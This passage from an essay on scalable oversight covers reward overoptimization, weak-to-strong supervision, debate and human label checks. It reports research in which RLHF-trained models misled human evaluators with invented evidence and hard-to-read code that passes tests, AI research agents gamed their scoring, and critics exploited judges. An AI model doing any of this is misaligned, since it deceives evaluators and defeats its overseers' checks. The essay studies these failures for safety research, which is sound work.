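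Purely random errors wouldn't produce this fall. If a proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would always raise the true score, though by less than the proxy score. If noise and quality varied equally, the true score would rise half as much. The proxies' errors were probably larger on the unusual answers that heavy optimization finds.

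Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 serve as the true score. Adding a length correction to training didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

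A recent update deals with how many labels are needed. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest possible gain in true score is

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answer quality, $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is now the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound depends on $M$ because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, which limits how far above average the best of them can be. If $pM$ rises from a thousand to a million, the second limit rises only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Developers should therefore let $K$ increase as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$.

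In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The proof of the law assumes that the starting model contains no information about which answers are good, and that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of any other. Neither assumption holds for a pretrained model, so the law does not show that the human labels set a ceiling on the model's quality.

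### Approval without correctness

Gao and colleagues' gold model gave the true score by definition, but real graders can be fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human evaluators could be misled. One group of 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Another group of ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

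The researchers got the correct answers for the reading task from readers who had no time limit, and they checked each program with an average of 34 tests. For the reading task, they trained one model against a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from LMArena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

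| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, LMArena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain this.

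The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while an earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. When training rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

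*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with the original paper's training. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

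Chandna and colleagues repeated the LMArena version with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and reasoning but without the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retest the other two settings.

The original experiment therefore probably overstates how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people. It is stronger evidence that approval rates can be a poor measure of quality, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers, whatever led the models to write them. A developer who saw only the approval rates would have judged all three training runs successful.

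### How many correct labels a weak judge can save

A developer can use a small set of correct labels to estimate a judge's bias and correct for it. The judge grades many answers, and the developer compares its grades with the correct labels on a random sample of them. If the judge overrates the model by five points on the sample, the developer subtracts five points from the model's overall score. Developers hope that a cheap judge and a few expensive labels can replace many expensive labels.

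Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the saving is small when the model is at least as good as the judge. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. However many verdicts the judge gives, an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy still needs at least a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the labels that the developer would need without a judge. Their theorem is that

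$$0.5 \le \text{agreement} \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct, and $b$ is the model's accuracy, as before. At best, the judge halves the number of labels, because its own mistakes are at least as common as the ones it is supposed to find.

For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a developer needs 900 correct labels to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. A judge that rejects every wrong answer and one in nine right answers is also 90% accurate. Its $\rho^2$ is 4/9, which reduces the number of labels needed to 500. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones is 85% accurate, but its $\rho^2$ is only about 0.07, so the developer needs about 836 labels. No judge with an accuracy of 90% or less could reduce the number below 450.

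Without correction, a weaker judge can even rank models in reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and developers use its answers as the answer key. Two models get the same 80 right, but the first also gets 10 more right and the second gets 15 more. The first agrees with the judge on 90 questions, because it shares 10 of the judge's mistakes. The second shares only 5 and agrees on 85, so it scores lower although it is more accurate.

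A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. The best models are usually separated by a few points.

In experiments with multiple-choice questions and experts' verdicts on chatbot answers, yes-or-no verdicts could save less than half of the labels, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Better judges can save more. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the minimum share of labels still needed falls from half to a quarter. This can happen where checking an answer is much easier than writing it, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialized judge.

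The theorem also applies to human graders. If a majority of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. The theorem also assumes that somebody can supply correct labels, and finding them is the main difficulty when a model surpasses the best experts.

### Which test fits which claim

The four meanings of "exceed" therefore need different tests. This table compares five designs:

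| Design | Better answers than the demonstrations | More accurate labels than one annotator | Better than a model trained on the same labels | Better judgment than the best people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ground truth | Yes, if answers are right or wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the best people take the same test |
| Expert panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aggregated labels | Yes, as a measure of the group's preference | Yes, except for shared errors | Yes, except for shared errors | No |
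| Delayed outcomes | Yes, if the answers make predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the best people predict in advance |
| Weaker stand-ins for people | Only for the stand-ins' answers | Only for the stand-ins' labels | Yes, with the stand-ins' labels | Only by analogy |

Tests with known but hidden answers give the clearest results. The test of guessing bloggers' gender, for example, could show that a model beats the best people if specialists also took it. But such tests may not resemble the open-ended work that people want to evaluate.

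Expert panels suit open-ended work better, but experts are expensive and their verdicts are hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the comparison also becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. This is a particular problem for self-rewarding training, where each round produces a new model to compare with the last. A panel can show that a model labels better than an ordinary annotator, but not that it judges better than the panel.

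Aggregated labels are cheaper, because several ordinary annotators can replace one expert as long as their errors are mostly independent. Developers sometimes aggregate judgments from several language models instead, but the models' errors often overlap. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models this overlap as a correlation between the judges' mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. By the paper's formula, a correlation of 0.3 lowers that to 74%, and adding any number of further judges would raise it only to about 77%.

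Later outcomes can settle questions that no grader can answer today. If a model and a group of specialists each predict which of two business plans will earn more, the actual earnings eventually show who was right, but only if someone tries both plans. Luck also affects the results, so if a model's choice turns out better 55% of the time, it takes about 400 independent cases to distinguish that from chance with reasonable confidence. Collecting that many results may take so long that developers replace the model several times in the meantime.

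The last design uses weaker graders, so researchers don't have to wait for a stronger model. They choose a task with known answers and have a small model or people with little time supply the labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues similarly gave their evaluators three minutes with passages that others had read without a time limit. Because the answers are known, researchers can check whether the trained model repeats the weaker graders' mistakes or corrects them. The result carries over to experts only if experts make similar kinds of mistakes. For example, a reward model that has never seen the passage fails in ways that a careful expert with the full text would not.

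## Supervising models stronger than their annotators

If self-training can't improve a model beyond the quality of its human preference data, models will stay close to human judgment on preferences. People could keep checking training labels much as they do now, because a label would rarely depend on something a careful annotator couldn't see. The models would also keep their annotators' shared errors. They could still far surpass people in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and tests replace annotators.

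Without such a ceiling, developers will have to approve training labels that they can't check. Suppose annotators are right on 80% of preference pairs and a model is right on 90%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 26% of pairs, and the model will be right in 69% of those cases. If the annotators always overrule the model, label accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If they never overrule it, they leave errors in the 8% of pairs where they were right and the model was wrong. The labels alone don't show who is right in a given disagreement.

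The elicitation view suggests a way around this problem. If a strong model can already distinguish good answers from bad ones, its supervisors' labels can contain some errors as long as they make clear what the supervisors want from it.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

To test that idea without waiting for superhuman models, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small models play the part of people. For each task, the team at OpenAI trained a small model on ground truth and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels. This is weak-to-strong supervision. Another copy of the large model learned from ground truth, to show what it could do with correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

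$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{truth}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Each $A$ is a model's accuracy on a test with known answers. If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on ground truth 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

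On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size.

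The results were worst on the task that matters most for preference training, where the labels were comparisons of the kind used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the model trained on ground truth 75%, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would reach about 61.5%. The PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first learned to predict the text of the answers, without their labels. It reached 30–40% when the team also stopped training at the best moment, which they needed ground truth to find.

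Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling went so much worse. One possible reason is that preference labels depend partly on what a particular company asked its annotators to reward, which a model could not have learned in pretraining.

A high PGR on one dataset can also fail to carry over to others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others. A Llama model trained on UltraFeedback recovered 73% of the gap on new pairs from the same dataset, but on Anthropic's helpfulness data it beat its weak teacher by only 0.6 percentage points. The lead grew to 4.4 points when the team kept the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. Weak labels explained only about 1.2 points of an average shortfall of 6.4 on unfamiliar datasets, so most of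 the shortfall would have appeared with correct labels too.

PGR is also unstable when the gap is small. In one of Le and colleagues' tests, a student beat its teacher by 0.82 points and scored a PGR of about 1,000%, because the model trained on ground truth was less than a tenth of a point better than the teacher.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Theories of weak-to-strong supervision therefore address why the student copies imperfectly and why its differences from the teacher improve its performance.

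One explanation is that a student learns the truth in its teacher's labels sooner than it learns the mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work this out for simple networks in which only the last layer learns. They break the teacher's predictions down into patterns $\phi_i$ with strengths $a_i$. After training for a time $t$, the student predicts

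$$f_t(x) = \sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\, a_i\, \phi_i(x)$$

where $\psi_i$ is the speed at which it picks up pattern $i$. Suppose the truth lies in a pattern with a speed of 1 and the teacher's mistakes lie in patterns with a speed of 0.01. At $t = 5$, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the mistakes. By $t = 500$, it has learned 99% of the mistakes as well, and its advantage has gone.

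Oliveira and Paquette find a limit to this gain. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is never less than the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. For some targets, stopping training at the right time gives an improvement of that order.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that can learn new features. An image of a dog, for example, might show an easy feature (the face), a hard one (the tail), or both. The weak teacher can use only the easy feature, so it guesses when an image shows just a tail. But it correctly labels images that show both, and the student can learn about tails from those. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's mistakes early in training. In the experiments, training until the student fitted every label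 brought its error back to about the teacher's level.

A student can outperform its teacher without being a stronger model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), both are linear regression models trained to completion with the same rule. The student learns from fresh examples labelled by the teacher, but too few to reconstruct the whole teacher, and what it misses may be mostly noise. It also misses much of the truth if it has too few examples, and it copies the noise if it has too many. Under the right conditions, a number of examples between these extremes lets the student beat its teacher, even though it has no information that the teacher lacked.

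This result is the most relevant of these to self-training, where the labeling model and the learning model have the same capacity. The match isn't exact, because Zeinalpour and Najafi's student starts from scratch, while a self-rewarding model continues from the parameters that produced the labels and so begins with their errors.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closest to the elicitation view. They study a simplified reward model whose score is a sum over many tasks, each depending on one feature of the answer. Pretraining has narrowed the feature for a given task to a space of $s$ dimensions, out of a much larger number $d$, but hasn't identified it. Training on a weak model's labels then finds the feature, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of $d$. If $s$ is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples.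 The weak model's errors limit how precisely the student can locate the feature.

These theories depend on the teacher's mistakes being hard to copy, but human mistakes may be easy to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors, perhaps because a large model has had little training in imitating a small one. But its pretraining text is full of human beliefs and misconceptions, so it has had a lot of training in imitating people. A model that can predict exactly how an annotator will go wrong could fit the annotator's labels by reproducing the errors. Burns and colleagues also point out that their students had probably seen similar tasks solved by people in pretraining. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to draw out.

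### A search for better methods by AI agents

Preference labels remained a weak point until Anthropic had its own models work on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on pairs of chat answers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

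Some of the methods carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the best one reached 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

The researchers also applied one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 with the small models, to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a set of preferences about helpfulness. This failed to produce a clear improvement, since the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise.

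How the method works suggests why. It treats each weak label as evidence with an estimated error rate and combines it with the strong model's own estimate of which answer is better. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak label favours B. If such labels are right 60% of the time, the combined probability for A is 73%, and the method overrules the label. If the strong model had given A only 52%, the combined probability would be 42%, and the label would stand. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the pretrained version of Sonnet 4 had preferences too slight to correct many labels. They suspect this is because they asked it to choose between A and B without letting it reason first.

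The agents also found ways to game the scoring, and the researchers had to detect and disqualify those entries.

Even the honest results relied on an outside signal. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and each time received a PGR score, which is calculated from those labels. Developers supervising a model beyond human ability would have no such score. They would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and trust it to work on tasks without them. Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many subjects could transfer in this way, and could even train models to assess research that has no simple measure of success. The result with Sonnet 4 suggests that no one has found such a method yet.

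### Critiques and debate

Developers can also try to improve the labels themselves by helping annotators. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI on work that people can't reliably judge unaided. The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model points out possible faults in an answer before a person grades it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but they are also better critics.

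In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Supporters hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

The best recent evidence from people comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants judged pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some questioned a single adviser, who argued for one statement whether or not it was true. The researchers ran the debates with AI judges too:

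| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people and a single adviser didn't, which matters because in ordinary preference training, as with a single adviser, one model tries to win approval and nobody argues back. But 57.6% accuracy isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had also arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, which left debate more to correct. Most of the weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss a case, the only judge with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than the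 only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

Elasky and colleagues may explain why AI judges benefit from a critic in some experiments and not in others. They had weaker models judge a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. In the other two, it made no difference.

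The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only if the judge checked its claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, which the judge could then work through. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges checked much less once they had a critique, and treated it as testimony to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

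Many preference judgments contain little that can be checked this way. A person can look up a date that a critic disputes, but can't look up whether an answer is condescending. Debate may therefore help more with the factual parts of a preference than with the parts that depend on taste.

These experiments tested debate on finished models. Judging is harder during training, because the models being trained learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticize them, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solution's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critique's reward was the remainder, so with six favourable votes the solution earned 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

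Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues report this as a PGR of 45% ($2.1/4.7$), measured from the accuracy of the model trained without a critic. Burns and colleagues' definition would instead measure from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, which gives a PGR of about 76% with a critic and 56% without.

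The stability matters more than the two extra points. A developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so with a method whose accuracy then declines, they will probably stop too late.

The success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without the limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. But some flaws take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They could see that the critic was exploiting the judge because they had the answers to the problems. On open-ended work, a critic that wins this way might look like a good one.

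### What people still supply

Even if these methods improve until models produce nearly all of their own labels, people would still have to decide what the labels should reward. Pretraining teaches a model what many people value, but not whose values a particular assistant should follow, or how it should weigh a user's wishes against the risk to others. A few human labels can reveal preferences that a model couldn't guess, such as the preference for poems about the sun that Internal Coherence Maximization failed to recover.

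People can also guide a model with written principles, which are easier to inspect and argue about than 100,000 preference labels. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of it explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it includes firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A model could suggest this order of priorities, but people have to decide whether to adopt it.

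The weakness of supervising a model with written principles is that the model has to interpret them, and a model that labels 100,000 pairs applies its own interpretation to every one. For example, when an amateur novelist asks whether a manuscript is ready for publishers, a model could read "be honest but kind" as favouring either a tactful no or praise that avoids the question. If it adopts the second reading, all its labels will share the same error.

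People can check whether a model has misread a principle by writing cases where two interpretations give different verdicts and seeing which one the model chooses. They don't need to be better than the model at the task, because they only have to know what they meant by the principle. This check could keep working as models improve. But it covers only the misreadings somebody thought to test, and a clear instruction doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In the stress tests of unsupervised elicitation, most methods sorted statements by their politics even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

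The remaining check is ground truth on a sample of cases, which the other checks can't replace. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a student that learns from several weak supervisors. They describe two situations with the same inputs, supervisor labels and resulting students, where only the correct labels differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels produces a student that is better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Any method without correct labels can't distinguish the two, however much unlabelled data it has, so it will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

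A limited number of correct labels is enough to settle the question. The number needed depends on how much remains undecided between the supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. Li and Cai assume that the student's predictions change in proportion to its labels, which isn't true of a language model in ordinary training. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on that assumption, because a developer who can't tell two situations apart will make the same decision in both.

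The hopeful view is that people need only choose the values, write them down, test how the model interprets them and check a random sample of its labels, while the model does the rest. This is realistic if Burns and colleagues are right that a strong model usually understands the task already. Anthropic trained an assistant on a model's own labels, and it scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's production human labels, which is some evidence that the model can do its part of this work.

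Critics object that the failures that matter most could escape all of these checks, some because they would be too rare to find. If 300 randomly chosen labels are all correct, a developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are wrong. But if one label in 10,000 rewards something dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a label. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 30,000.

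A larger sample wouldn't help if the people who provided its answers were wrong, because the check would favour a model that copied their mistakes over one that was right. Hidden test results or later outcomes would avoid this, but for some work neither may be available in time. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code that nobody can fully evaluate for safety.

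Supporters can reply that a misread principle would usually cause errors in easy cases as well as hard ones, so people would have a fair chance of noticing it. That is plausible for misreadings, but much less so for a model that has learned to give the answers people would approve, because it makes mistakes only where its supervisors make them too.
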